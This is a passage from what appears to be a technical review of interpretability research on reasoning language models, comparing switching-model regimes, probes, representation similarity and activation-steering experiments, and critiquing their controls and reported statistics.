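The analyst should compress all four sets with a single method fitted to them together, since separate encoders could create differences of their own. Each model would assign somewhat low probability to the other's text, and this alone might disturb its activations. The analyst should therefore also add textbook solutions, which neither model wrote, to help show how much of any remaining difference is due to unfamiliar text.

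## Other measurements of hidden activity during reasoning

Switching models also fit the hidden activity of language models that have had no reasoning fine-tuning. Carson and Reisizadeh studied eight such models, most of them ordinary chat models, with between 2 and 70 billion parameters, on questions about arithmetic, common sense and general facts. The results show how much structure the method finds in these models, but without a reasoning model for comparison, they can't show what reasoning fine-tuning changes.

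### Regimes in ordinary chat models

Carson and Reisizadeh recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence and kept 40 principal components, which capture about half of the variance. A single linear rule predicted the next activation with an $R^2$ of 0.51. Its errors formed several clusters, and BIC indicated four regimes. With four regimes, $R^2$ rose to 0.68 on held-out traces. In a separate test on the same 40 components, $R^2$ was 0.58 with one regime and 0.74 with four.

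Some of this gain may come from hindsight. If the next value is +1 or −1 at random, a single rule can do no better than predict 0, for an $R^2$ of 0. An analyst who assigns one of two states, "up" or "down", after seeing the value gets an $R^2$ of 1, even though the value was unpredictable. Carson and Reisizadeh's formula uses only the activations up to the current sentence, but they computed the regime probabilities with a procedure that normally uses later sentences too. If it did so here, 0.68 is too high. Harrasse and colleagues found much smaller gains over a single rule, between 0.035 and 0.116 on GSM8K and MATH-500.

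The traces were also very short. About 9,800 of them yielded some 40,000 transitions, or roughly four each, so a typical trace has no more transitions than there are regimes. The team dropped transitions in which the activation barely moved, which removes the stretches of little change that Harrasse and colleagues would count as persistence. The regimes are clusters that Carson and Reisizadeh interpret as phases such as breaking a problem down, exploring, or getting stuck in a loop.

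Their transfer tests help gauge the size of the differences between base and reasoning models. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K had an $R^2$ of 0.73 on that benchmark and 0.65 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. When applied to a different model, Mistral-7B, on GSM8K, their $R^2$ was 0.48. When Harrasse and colleagues swapped rules between a base model and its reasoning version, $R^2$ fell by about 0.10 on average. That is close to the 0.08 drop from changing task and well below the 0.25 drop from changing model family. The two teams compress activations differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that fine-tuning alters the dynamics about as much as a new kind of question does.

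In one experiment, the regimes predicted an outcome they had not been fitted to. Carson and Reisizadeh fed misinformation to Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT over about 50 sentences and repeatedly measured how much probability each model gave to the false claim. A model with three regimes predicted with 88% and 85% accuracy whether the language model would end up endorsing the claim. Simpler methods reached between 52% and 78%, depending on which of the paper's two inconsistent sets of figures one uses. The regimes were useful there, but the task was designed to have two clear outcomes, which a mathematics solution does not have.

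### A search for reasoning phases that failed

Gupta and Kumar applied the same kind of model to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues study, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted it to layer-16 activations from 997 traces on MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 is drawn from, and compared the inferred states with labelled phases of reasoning.

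Their measure of agreement was normalised mutual information (NMI). In one common version, for states $S$ and phases $P$,

$$\text{NMI}(S,P) = \frac{2\,I(S;P)}{H(S) + H(P)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a label, and $I(S;P)$ is how much of the uncertainty about the phase disappears once the state is known. NMI is 0 if the state carries no information about the phase and 1 if each determines the other. Gupta and Kumar never got a value above 0.005, in any of three experimental conditions. With two equally common states and two equally common phases, 0.005 means that state and phase match 54% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

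The states did vary with position in the trace ($\chi^2 = 2343$) and the grammatical type of the token ($\chi^2 = 293$). These statistics grow with the amount of data, so they establish that the associations exist but not that they are strong. Position and phase should overlap somewhat, since a solution begins with setting up the problem and ends with an answer. If the states vary with position but are almost unrelated to the phases, either the association with position is weak or the phases recur throughout a trace, as calculating and checking often do in R1's style.

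Gupta and Kumar also looked for changes at the boundaries between phases and found a shift of 0.29 standard deviations along the second principal component. The shift is statistically reliable but small. If both groups of values follow bell curves, a random value from the group with the higher average would exceed a random value from the other about 58% of the time.

They conclude from this that reasoning is a "continuous dynamical process", but their own explanation for the failure makes that conclusion less certain. They report that how much a direction varies has no relation to how well it separates phases (a rank correlation of −0.025), and that standard compression therefore discards the phase signal. A switching model fitted to the compressed data would miss the phases even if they were perfectly discrete. The experiment is good evidence that principal components and a switching model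 don't recover phases in this network, but weaker evidence that no discrete phases exist.

### Whether the two findings can be reconciled

Harrasse and colleagues found a state in R1-Distill-Llama-8B where expressions of uncertainty and checks are concentrated. Gupta and Kumar found nothing similar, and several differences in method could explain why.

| | Harrasse and colleagues | Gupta and Kumar |
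|---|---|---|
| Problems used to compare states with stages | GSM8K | MATH |
| Layer | 31 in the main results for Llama | 16 |
| Compression | CEBRA | Principal components |
| Measure of agreement | Share of each stage that falls in each state | NMI over all labels |

The compression method matters most. CEBRA learns from the order of sentences, so it can keep a feature that changes slowly along a trace even if it accounts for little of the variance. When Harrasse and colleagues used principal components instead, they too got many short-lived states. But a method that favours slowly changing features will also favour position in the trace, which is what Gupta and Kumar's states followed. The state that contains most of the final answers in Harrasse and colleagues' results could therefore just mark the end of a trace.

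The layer could matter as well. The last layer's activation at the end of a sentence largely determines the first word of the next sentence, so layer 31 may separate sentences that precede "Wait" from the rest more easily than layer 16 does. The unit of text is another possible cause. States fitted to every token can vary with token type, and these differences could easily obscure differences between kinds of reasoning. States fitted at sentence ends can't vary much in this way, because the last token of a sentence is nearly always a punctuation mark.

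We can roughly estimate how much of the gap the measure of agreement explains. In the 1.5B Qwen model, one state contains 78% of the expressions of uncertainty. Suppose these expressions make up 5% of all sentences, there are five states and seven stages, and the states and stages don't otherwise match. The NMI then depends on how many of the other sentences are in that state.

| Share of other sentences in that state | NMI |
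|---|---|
| 20% | 0.021 |
| 40% | 0.008 |
| 60% | 0.002 |

If the state were rare elsewhere, the value would be about four times the highest that Gupta and Kumar found, and any other match between states and stages would raise it further. The measure alone can therefore reconcile the findings only if the state is common everywhere.

The two papers differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference is responsible. An analyst could find out by taking one set of traces with one set of phase labels, recording sentence-end activations at both layers, compressing them with both methods, and computing both measures for each of the four combinations. Comparing sentences at similar positions in their traces would also help. If the states no longer matched the stages in that comparison, the states would be a record of progress through the text.

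### What activations contain before and after a trace

*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured whether activations get closer to the right answer, which neither of the other teams did. It studied seven models of the Qwen2.5-7B family: two trained only to predict text (one specialised in mathematics), two chat models, and three reasoning models, two trained by distillation and one by reinforcement learning. The study used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a label from an activation. Here the label was the correct answer to a true-or-false or multiple-choice question, and the activation came from the final layer at the last token. If a probe is accurate, the activation contains information about the answer, whether or not the model can express it.

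The tasks were logic puzzles (Zebra), chains of deduction (MuseD), math problems (MATH), and spotting invented content (HaluEval). The first column below gives the base model's probe accuracy, in percent, before it writes anything. The other two columns give the largest improvement over the base model, in percentage points, among the other six models.

| Task | Probe accuracy, base model | Gain in probe accuracy | Gain in written answers |
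|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, hard, true or false | 60.3 | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| MuseD, hard, true or false | 92.4 | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| MATH, true or false | 64.9 | 10.8 | 49.1 |
| MATH, multiple choice | 61.0 | 12.1 | 54.3 |
| HaluEval, true or false | 60.0 | 2.4 | 10.8 |

Further training therefore adds little to what a model's activations contain after it has processed the question but before it starts writing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already has the ability after pre-training and that the improvement happens as it writes.

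The contrast is probably smaller than it looks in the table. On the multiple-choice version of MATH, always giving the most common answer scores 50%. Since the gain was 54 points, the base model's written answers scored below 46%, worse than guessing, so part of the gain must come from following the answer format better. The probes avoid this problem because they don't need the model to write anything. Zhang and colleagues also tested probes on a network with random weights, where they should fail. They mostly did, but on the multiple-choice version of MuseD they reached 35–57% when guessing gives 25%, so the probe itself must be learning part of that task.

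To track activations as the models wrote, the team added increasingly long portions of each trace to the question, up to 5,120 tokens, and probed again. Probe accuracy rose as the trace got longer on Zebra and MATH, most in the stronger reasoning models, and hardly changed on HaluEval. On MuseD, where accuracy was nearly perfect from the start, it tended to fall, most in the strong reasoning models. Long reasoning can evidently degrade an initially correct judgment, which fits with reasoning models doing worse on some simple tests.

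The probe's first score is also a poor predictor of whether the written answer will be right. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a correctly answered problem gets a higher probe score than a wrongly answered one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Hard tasks, true or false | Chat model, before → after trace | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before → after trace |
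|---|---|---|
| MuseD | 0.57 → 0.85 | 0.53 → 0.88 |
| Zebra | 0.55 → 0.86 | 0.51 → 0.62 |
| MATH | 0.59 → 0.70 | 0.57 → 0.90 |

They write that the reasoning model is no better than the chat model at using the information in its activations to answer correctly. That follows from their rank correlations, but by AUC the reasoning model has the closer match on two of the three tasks.

### What drives the change during writing

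A trace gives a model more text to work from and also more computation, because every extra token passes through all the layers. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues kept the weights of the chat model fixed and changed what came after the question:

- a row of dots as long as the model's own trace,
- the question repeated up to five times,
- a trace of the same length about an unrelated problem,
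- a relevant trace written by the base model, by the chat model itself, or by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

Dots, repetition and unrelated traces did not improve probe accuracy. When the chat model processed a relevant trace, its accuracy was closer to the pattern of the model that wrote the trace than to its own usual pattern. The base model's activations also improved when it processed traces by DeepSeek-R1. The preprint calls the meaning of the text the "dominant driver" of the change, and the ICML 2026 abstract of *Reasoning as State Transition* calls it the "key driver".

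This is part of the crossed design that would separate the effects of text and weights on latent policy states, and here the text mattered more. The same may not be true of the states. A good trace works out the answer and often states it, so any competent model that processes the trace will have the answer in its activations, but persistence and the number of states don't depend on the answer in this way. Still, the result shows that two models with different training can have very similar activity on the same text, which makes it harder to assume that the differences Harrasse and colleagues found have a purely internal explanation. In the main tests, only the chat model processed text from other models. Having the reasoning model process the base model's short solutions would show whether its activity keeps any of its usual character without its usual text.

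### Comparing two models on the same text

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, compared activations from a base and a tuned model at the same token positions in the same text, so differences in writing can't affect the result. One of their measures, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of the activations. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per token and the average of each column subtracted, then

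$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

The first measure equals 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. The second is based on lists of the tokens most similar to each token in each model. For each token, it is the number of tokens that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in either. If each list has ten tokens and they share six, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43.

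RLVR left the overall arrangement nearly unchanged but altered which tokens were close neighbours. Simple classifiers trained on the base model's activations still worked on those of the tuned model. Long RLVR training also rotated the arrangement. Supervised fine-tuning distorted the arrangement, and classifiers transferred less well. Chan and colleagues describe RLVR as improving the routes a model takes through an existing landscape, and supervised fine-tuning as changing the landscape.

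They also turned each model into an embedding model, which represents a whole text as one vector for tasks such as search. Starting from an RLVR-trained model instead of its base changed scores by between −0.26 and +0.67 points across four pairs of models and three groups of tests. These differences are all small, but some are larger than the variation between repeated runs, so "no effect" is a slight overstatement. Supervised fine-tuning was tested on only one pair of models, both 0.6B. The score fell by 12 points on one group of tests and rose by a point or less on the other two.

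If two models' activations on the same text differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, a switching model can describe both with the same sequence of states. Chan and colleagues' findings therefore suggest that, for RLVR, any large difference in latent policy states would come mostly from the tuned model writing different text. CKA could miss a subtle exception, because it depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, and Gupta and Kumar found that those directions have no special connection with reasoning phases. The changed neighbourhoods are also consistent with such an exception.

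A change in the activations themselves is more plausible for distilled models, which appear in three of Harrasse and colleagues' four pairs. Huan and colleagues' comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning suggests the same.

### Policies inside the layers

The phrase "internal policy" has another meaning in Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*. Tan and colleagues take the conversion that turns the top layer's activation into next-token probabilities and apply it to the activation $H^l$ of any layer $l$:

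$$\pi^l = \text{softmax}(H^l E_u^\top),$$

where $E_u$ is the matrix that turns an activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each layer then has a policy in the strict sense, a probability for every possible next token, though the model never samples from it except at the top. A latent policy state describes how activity moves from sentence to sentence at one layer. A layer policy describes how a prediction develops from layer to layer at one token. A model could change in either respect without changing in the other.

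Tan and colleagues measured the entropy of these layer policies in Qwen and Llama models. In both families, entropy was high in early layers, where many tokens had similar probabilities, and close to zero at the top. It stayed high until the last three layers in Llama models but fell gradually in Qwen models. They also measured how much the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each position separately, changes the entropy. In Qwen3-4B, it raised entropy in layers 1–6, made little difference in layers 7–26, and lowered it in layers 27–36. They describe these as stages of exploring, drawing on stored knowledge, and converging on an answer.

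High entropy in an early layer doesn't necessarily mean that the model is exploring. The conversion matrix is meant for top-layer activations, and earlier ones may hold information in a form that it can't decode. Entropy also depends on the size of the activations. If two tokens have scores of 1 and 0, their probabilities are 73% and 27%; if the vector is five times as long, they become 99.3% and 0.7%. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, which by itself would lower the entropy in later layers.

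The difference between the families is relevant to the latent policy states because Harrasse and colleagues' main results for Llama come from layer 31, one of the last few layers, where Llama's predictions suddenly sharpen. The Llama pair also differs most from the others, with higher persistence but hardly more states on average. This may be partly because the two families form predictions differently in the last layers.

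### A difference in activity and a better answer

These measurements record activations without altering them. They can establish that base and reasoning models differ, where in the network they differ, and whether the difference correlates with correct answers. Such a correlation could exist even if the activation pattern had no effect on what the model wrote next, because good reasoning in the text both makes a correct answer more likely and gives the activations a recognisable pattern.

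An activation can also contain the right information without the model using it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model worked on a bracket-matching task, which requires keeping count of open brackets. Linear probes recovered that count from its activations with 82.0% accuracy, but the model's answers after a complete trace were right 0.0% of the time.

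## Interventions on activations, weights and partial traces

To find out whether a pattern in a model's activations affects its answers, researchers have to intervene and see whether the answers change. Harrasse and colleagues report that steering base models' activations with rules fitted to a reasoning model lets them solve problems they had failed before, and that using the states to discard unpromising traces early improves answers. Neither experiment has the controls it needs. Better-controlled experiments by other teams suggest that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation may change more.

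### Policy transplantation

Harrasse and colleagues call their steering experiment policy transplantation. They fit a switching model to a reasoning model's activations and use it to nudge the base model as it writes, leaving the base model's weights alone. Every 20 tokens, a program goes through these steps:

1. Take the base model's current activation, rescale it with the reasoning model's averages and standard deviations, and compress it with the reasoning model's encoder. Call the result $z$.
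2. Find the state whose average position is closest to $z$.
3. Look up that state in the reasoning model's transition matrix and pick the most probable next state, $k^*$.
4. Predict the next compressed vector twice. The ordinary prediction weights each state's rule by its probability $p(k)$ of coming next. The steered prediction uses the weights

$$q(k) = \frac{p(k)\,e^{\beta[k=k^*]}}{\sum_j p(j)\,e^{\beta[j=k^*]}},$$

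where $[k=k^*]$ is 1 for the chosen state and 0 for the others, and $\beta = 8$.

5. Subtract the ordinary prediction from the steered one, convert the difference into a direction among full activations, and push the base model's activation that way.

Suppose again that $z$ is a single number, 0.8, and that the rules are $0.9z + 0.1$ in state 2 and $0.5z - 1$ in state 3. The model is in state 2, and it stays there with probability 0.8 or moves to state 3 with probability 0.2. The rules give 0.82 and −0.6, so the ordinary prediction is their weighted average, 0.54. The factor $e^8$ is almost 3,000, which raises the weight of state 2 to 0.9999. The steered prediction is therefore 0.82, which is 0.28 higher than the ordinary one.

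The procedure keeps only the direction of this difference. The push has a length of 8 or 80% of the activation's length, whichever is smaller. If the probability of staying were 0.99, the difference would be only 0.01, but the push would be just as strong.

In the example, the most probable next state is the current one. The same must usually be true in the real experiment, because the reasoning models' persistence averages about 0.8. Most of the time, the program therefore pushes the base model to stay in its current state, although Harrasse and colleagues describe the method as steering toward transitions typical of the reasoning model. In the trace about the baker's rolls, it would push a model that is calculating to keep calculating, when the right answer depends on stopping to check.

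The choice of layer is also odd. The team intervenes at layer 27 of the 1.5B Qwen model and layer 31 of Llama, which are the last layers if counting starts at zero. If the intervention applies to the layer's output, no later layer processes it, so it can directly change only the probabilities for one token in every 20. The rest of the trace changes only if that token changes. Ward and colleagues computed steering directions at all 32 layers of the Llama pair and found that those from around layer 10 worked best. Directions from later layers worked less well, and their effect could be explained by a boost to particular words.

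### Why a baseline of zero is misleading

The team tested the method on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. They sampled eight new answers to each problem with steering on and measured pass@8.

| Base model | Benchmark | Problems | Pass@8 with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 0.22 |
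| Llama, 8B | GSM8K | 30 | 0.46 |
| Llama, 8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 0.33 |
| Llama, 8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 0.28 |

Harrasse and colleagues compare these values with an unsteered baseline of zero, which they say holds "by construction". That zero comes from the same run used to select the problems, in which the model failed all eight attempts at each one. But a model can fail eight times by chance, and it would solve some of these problems in a new run without steering.

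| Chance of solving the problem on one try | Chance of failing all eight tries | Chance of solving it within eight new tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.83 |

A problem that the base model solves 5% of the time therefore has a good chance of entering the test set. Once included, it has a one-in-three chance of counting as a success for steering even if steering has no effect.

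The expected baseline depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose the chance $p$ of solving a problem on one try varies across the benchmark with density $b(1-p)^{b-1}$, so that the average is $1/(b+1)$. The average probability of failing $n$ times in a row is then $b/(b+n)$. Among problems that the model has failed eight times, the expected pass@8 in a new run is

$$1 - \frac{b/(b+16)}{b/(b+8)} = \frac{8}{b+16}.$$

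This gives 0.40 if the base model solves 20% of all problems on an average try, and 0.23 if it solves 5%. Real benchmarks won't follow this curve exactly, and the baseline would be lower if many of the problems were beyond the model, but most of the reported values are in the range that an unsteered model could reach. The 0.60 on GSM8K is harder to explain this way, though an unsteered model would need a success rate of only about 11% per try to reach it if all 50 problems were equally hard.

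On MMLU-Pro, most questions have ten options, so blind guessing would give a pass@8 of about 0.57. The steered Llama model reached 0.28.

The results include neither a new run of the unsteered model nor a run steered with random vectors of the same length. The random control matters because any disturbance makes a model's output more varied. That can give the model a small chance on problems it nearly always fails, but it can also cause mistakes on problems it usually solves, and a test restricted to failed problems doesn't detect those mistakes. Ward and colleagues included random noise among their controls and found that it made R1-Distill-Llama-8B write "wait" more often while the text stayed coherent.

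The published results also cover only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark for which the team had collected problems, and they leave out the 14B Qwen model entirely. They don't establish that steering helps. An unsteered run on the same problems might confirm that it does, and would take little effort.

### PrefixGuard

PrefixGuard is a method for choosing among a reasoning model's traces. Harrasse and colleagues give each state a value $V(s)$ based on whether traces that visit it tend to end in correct answers. A negative value means the state is associated with failure. A trace's detour score is the share of its sentences in states with negative values, so a trace with 3 such sentences out of 12 scores 0.25.

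For each problem, the model writes four partial traces, each up to a quarter of the token budget. PrefixGuard ranks them with a fixed formula that combines the detour score, the likelihood and value of the transitions between states, and a quality measure based on the compressed activations. The model finishes only the top-ranked one. It then writes more traces from the beginning, and another fixed formula determines the final answer.

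The baseline is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among complete traces. Both methods run on the same problems, those that the base models had failed eight times, so the selection does not make the comparison unfair. It also helps to explain why Qwen-14B scores only 5.5% on MATH-500. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | Benchmark | Problems | Majority vote | PrefixGuard | Gain |
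|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | GSM8K | 30 | 60.9 ± 3.1 | 68.8 ± 4.4 | 7.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 50 | 18.8 ± 4.4 | 25.5 ± 7.6 | 6.7 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 22.4 ± 3.7 | 26.0 ± 4.8 | 3.6 |
| | SVAMP | 18 | 54.2 ± 8.2 | 58.3 ± 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen, 14B | GSM8K | 18 | 87.5 ± 4.2 | 91.7 ± 0.0 | 4.2 |
| | MATH-500 | 32 | 5.5 ± 3.4 | 10.2 ± 5.1 | 4.7 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 50 | 30.2 ± 2.3 | 28.1 ± 5.4 | −2.1 |
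| | SVAMP | 21 | 87.5 ± 21.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 20.3 ± 3.1 | 20.8 ± 2.9 | 0.5 |
| | MATH-500 | 49 | 13.5 ± 2.3 | 16.7 ± 2.6 | 3.2 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 50 | 8.9 ± 2.7 | 9.9 ± 1.7 | 1.0 |
| | SVAMP | 27 | 68.8 ± 6.2 | 76.6 ± 6.8 | 7.8 |

PrefixGuard does better in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 points over all 12. Most of the individual gains are uncertain, because only three are larger than the standard deviations of both methods, and with 18 problems a gain of about four points is less than one problem. The consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain, since 11 or more wins out of 12 would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time if the settings were independent and the methods equally good.

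Some scores don't fit the stated numbers of problems. With PrefixGuard, Qwen-14B gets exactly 91.7% on GSM8K in every run, which matches 11 correct answers out of 12 but is impossible with 18 problems. Majority voting's 87.5 ± 21.7 on SVAMP matches three runs at 100% and one at 50%, but a run can't score 50% on 21 problems. The team probably used fewer problems in these two settings than it lists. If so, the largest gain in the table comes from one low-scoring run of majority voting on a handful of problems.

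Even a reliable gain might come from extra computation. Four quarter-length traces use as many tokens as one full trace, and finishing the best one brings the total to 1.75 full traces, not counting the additional traces PrefixGuard writes. Where they present the results, Harrasse and colleagues don't say how many additional traces there are or how many traces the majority vote uses, so it's unclear whether the two methods used the same amount of computation.

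It is also unclear how much the states contribute. PrefixGuard replaces majority voting with its own formula for picking the final answer, and that formula might help even if the model finished a randomly chosen one of the four partial traces. A scorer that used only the text, such as repeated expressions of doubt, might identify failing traces equally well. And because PrefixGuard selects among traces without altering any activations, it could at most show that the states predict success, not that they cause it.

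### A direction that only the reasoning model acts on

The backtracking experiment of Ward and colleagues has better controls and a narrower aim. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. The team then ran the same traces through both the distilled model and its base, Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a steering vector from each:

$$v = \text{average activation shortly before backtracking} - \text{average activation overall}.$$

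The vectors worked best when they came from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. The vector therefore reflects something that precedes the word "wait", and the base model represents it too. The vectors from the two models have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers would almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

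Adding either vector at layer 10 made the distilled model backtrack much more. Neither vector had this effect on the base model at any strength tested. The vector from the base model does not directly raise the next-token scores of "wait" and "but", so it doesn't cause backtracking just by promoting those words. Its effect was clearly larger than that of random noise, amplified activations, or vectors made in the same way from sentences of deduction or problem setup.

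Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation already present in the base model. This signal, perhaps something like doubt about the current approach, tends to come before backtracking, but only the distilled model backtracks in response to it.

The evidence covers a single pair of models. The signal is only part of the mechanism, since it is present in most of a trace and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. The team measured backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", which would miss a base model that changed course using different words. They also did not test whether the induced backtracking led to more correct answers.

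### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to close the gap in test scores between a base model and a reasoning model by steering alone. Their "hybrid model" adds to the base model a set of vectors that each produce one kind of reasoning behaviour, and a rule taken from the reasoning model for when to use each vector. If the hybrid scores nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have had most of the necessary abilities.

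**Finding the behaviours.** The team averaged the activations within each sentence of the reasoning models' traces and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that approximates each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned list:

$$a = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the three largest entries and sets the others to zero. Interpretability researchers normally use very long lists of directions, but the final lists here have only 5 to 15, so that each direction has to cover a broad type of sentence. A language model then read example sentences for each direction and gave it a name, such as "Problem Decomposition" or "Numeric Calculation Steps". Unlike the switching model, this method lets a sentence belong to several categories and makes no assumption about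 how one sentence follows another.

The categories look fairly robust. When the team retrained one autoencoder from five random starting points, an average of 93% of the directions matched between runs. A person who named 15 categories without seeing the model's names agreed with the model fully on eight and partly on six.

The autoencoder finds directions that describe activations but may not change behaviour, so the team trained a separate steering vector in the base model for each category. It ran the reasoning model's traces through the base model, found the tokens where the base model would have written something else, and labelled each with a category from the autoencoder. It then trained the vectors to make the reasoning model's token more probable at those points. A small network, trained at the same time, sets how strongly each vector is applied. The vectors are added at about 37%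 of the model's depth, so most of the base model's layers still process their effect.

For each token, the hybrid runs both models on the text so far. If their most probable next tokens agree, it outputs that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the strongest category in the reasoning model's activation, and the hybrid steers the base model with the corresponding vector. The base model then generates the token, so the reasoning model never supplies one directly.

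The team tested nine pairs on GSM8K, MATH-500 and 1,000 further problems from the same source as MATH-500. Four of the reasoning models are from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to base models. The share of the gap recovered is the hybrid's gain over the base model divided by the reasoning model's gain. The last column below shows the average of this share over the three tests.

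| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | MATH-500: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 / 68.1 / 93.4 | −2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 63.4 / 69.5 / 97.0 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 20% |
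| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Supervised, then RL | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3 / 36.2 / 36.6 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | RL | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 68% |

The hybrids recover an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but their results on the three tests average 8.5% for those models and reach 11% only when QwQ-32B is included. The difference between the training routes is large either way. It also appears when the base model is the same, since steering raises Qwen2.5-32B's MATH-500 score by 20.7 points with ORZ-32B as the guide and by only 5.4 with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

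In the ORZ pairs, the hybrid steers only about 5–12% of tokens. For the 1.5B and 32B pairs, the full method recovers about 77% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Further tests on these pairs randomized parts of the method to check which ones matter. Choosing the category at random reduced the recovery to 20–28%. Using random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random places recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one worse than its base model.

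### What the recovered gap contains

Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions cannot pass the answer to the base model. This is probably right, but the small number of interventions doesn't prove it. If a 500-token solution has 25 steered tokens, each with one of 15 categories, the choices could carry almost 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs about 10. The hybrid also uses the reasoning model to identify exactly where the base model is about to write something different from what the reasoning model would. Timing the interventions using only the base model's activations would remove this doubt.

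A more serious question is whether the hybrids recover skilled reasoning or ordinary solution-writing. The base models get a bare prompt that asks for an answer, while the reasoning models are also told to reason step by step. The team chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors, but this choice probably lowers the baseline. Some of the most common categories in the smaller ORZ pairs are "Answer Declaration" and "Step-by-Step Planning", which an instruction or a few worked examples might produce just as well. The ORZ-32B hybrid scores 81.8% on MATH-500, close to the 80.0% that Huan and colleagues measured for the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so steering may only have raised the base model to about the level of an ordinary assistant. Closing the remaining 14-point gap to ORZ-32B, and matching the much bigger gains that reasoning models make on AIME, may require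 something else.

The distilled pairs' low recovery could have causes other than new abilities. The distilled models' scores look too high for a limit of 2,048 tokens. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gets 93.4% on MATH-500, while Huan and colleagues measured 87.0% for the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Inflated scores would widen the gap and lower the share recovered. But the hybrids of the two smallest distilled pairs gain so little that correcting the scores would hardly raise their share.

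The choice of category may matter more. In the 14B distilled pair, 82% of the interventions on MATH-500 steer the base model towards restating the problem and 17% towards remarks about its own thinking. In the ORZ-32B pair, the most frequent category is performing calculations. R1's style differs from a base model's in many ways that have little to do with solving problems, so if a method intervenes wherever the two models disagree, many of its interventions will target those differences. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the low recovery to the vectors, because the categories were of similar quality for all models, but categories of similar quality may still differ in how useful they are.

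*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* acknowledges that the low recovery might come from limits in the vectors' training. The conference's plain-language summary of the paper omits this caveat and says that imitation taught the models "genuinely new skills".

The results also changed how the team describes its finding. An alternative conference abstract of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* counts five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones. The final version puts QwQ-32B in a separate category, and QwQ-32B's hybrid does about as well as those of the larger distilled models. Harrasse and colleagues cite a 2025 version for the general idea that post-training mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, but the final version supports this only for reinforcement learning.

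### Very small changes to the weights

Another way to find out how much has to change is to restrict the training itself. With LoRA, the smallest possible addition to a model's weights is a rank-1 adapter. If a layer normally multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wx + b\,(a \cdot x),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are trained vectors. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The vector $b$ works like a steering vector, and $a$ determines how strongly it applies to each input, so a rank-1 adapter learns both what to add and when.

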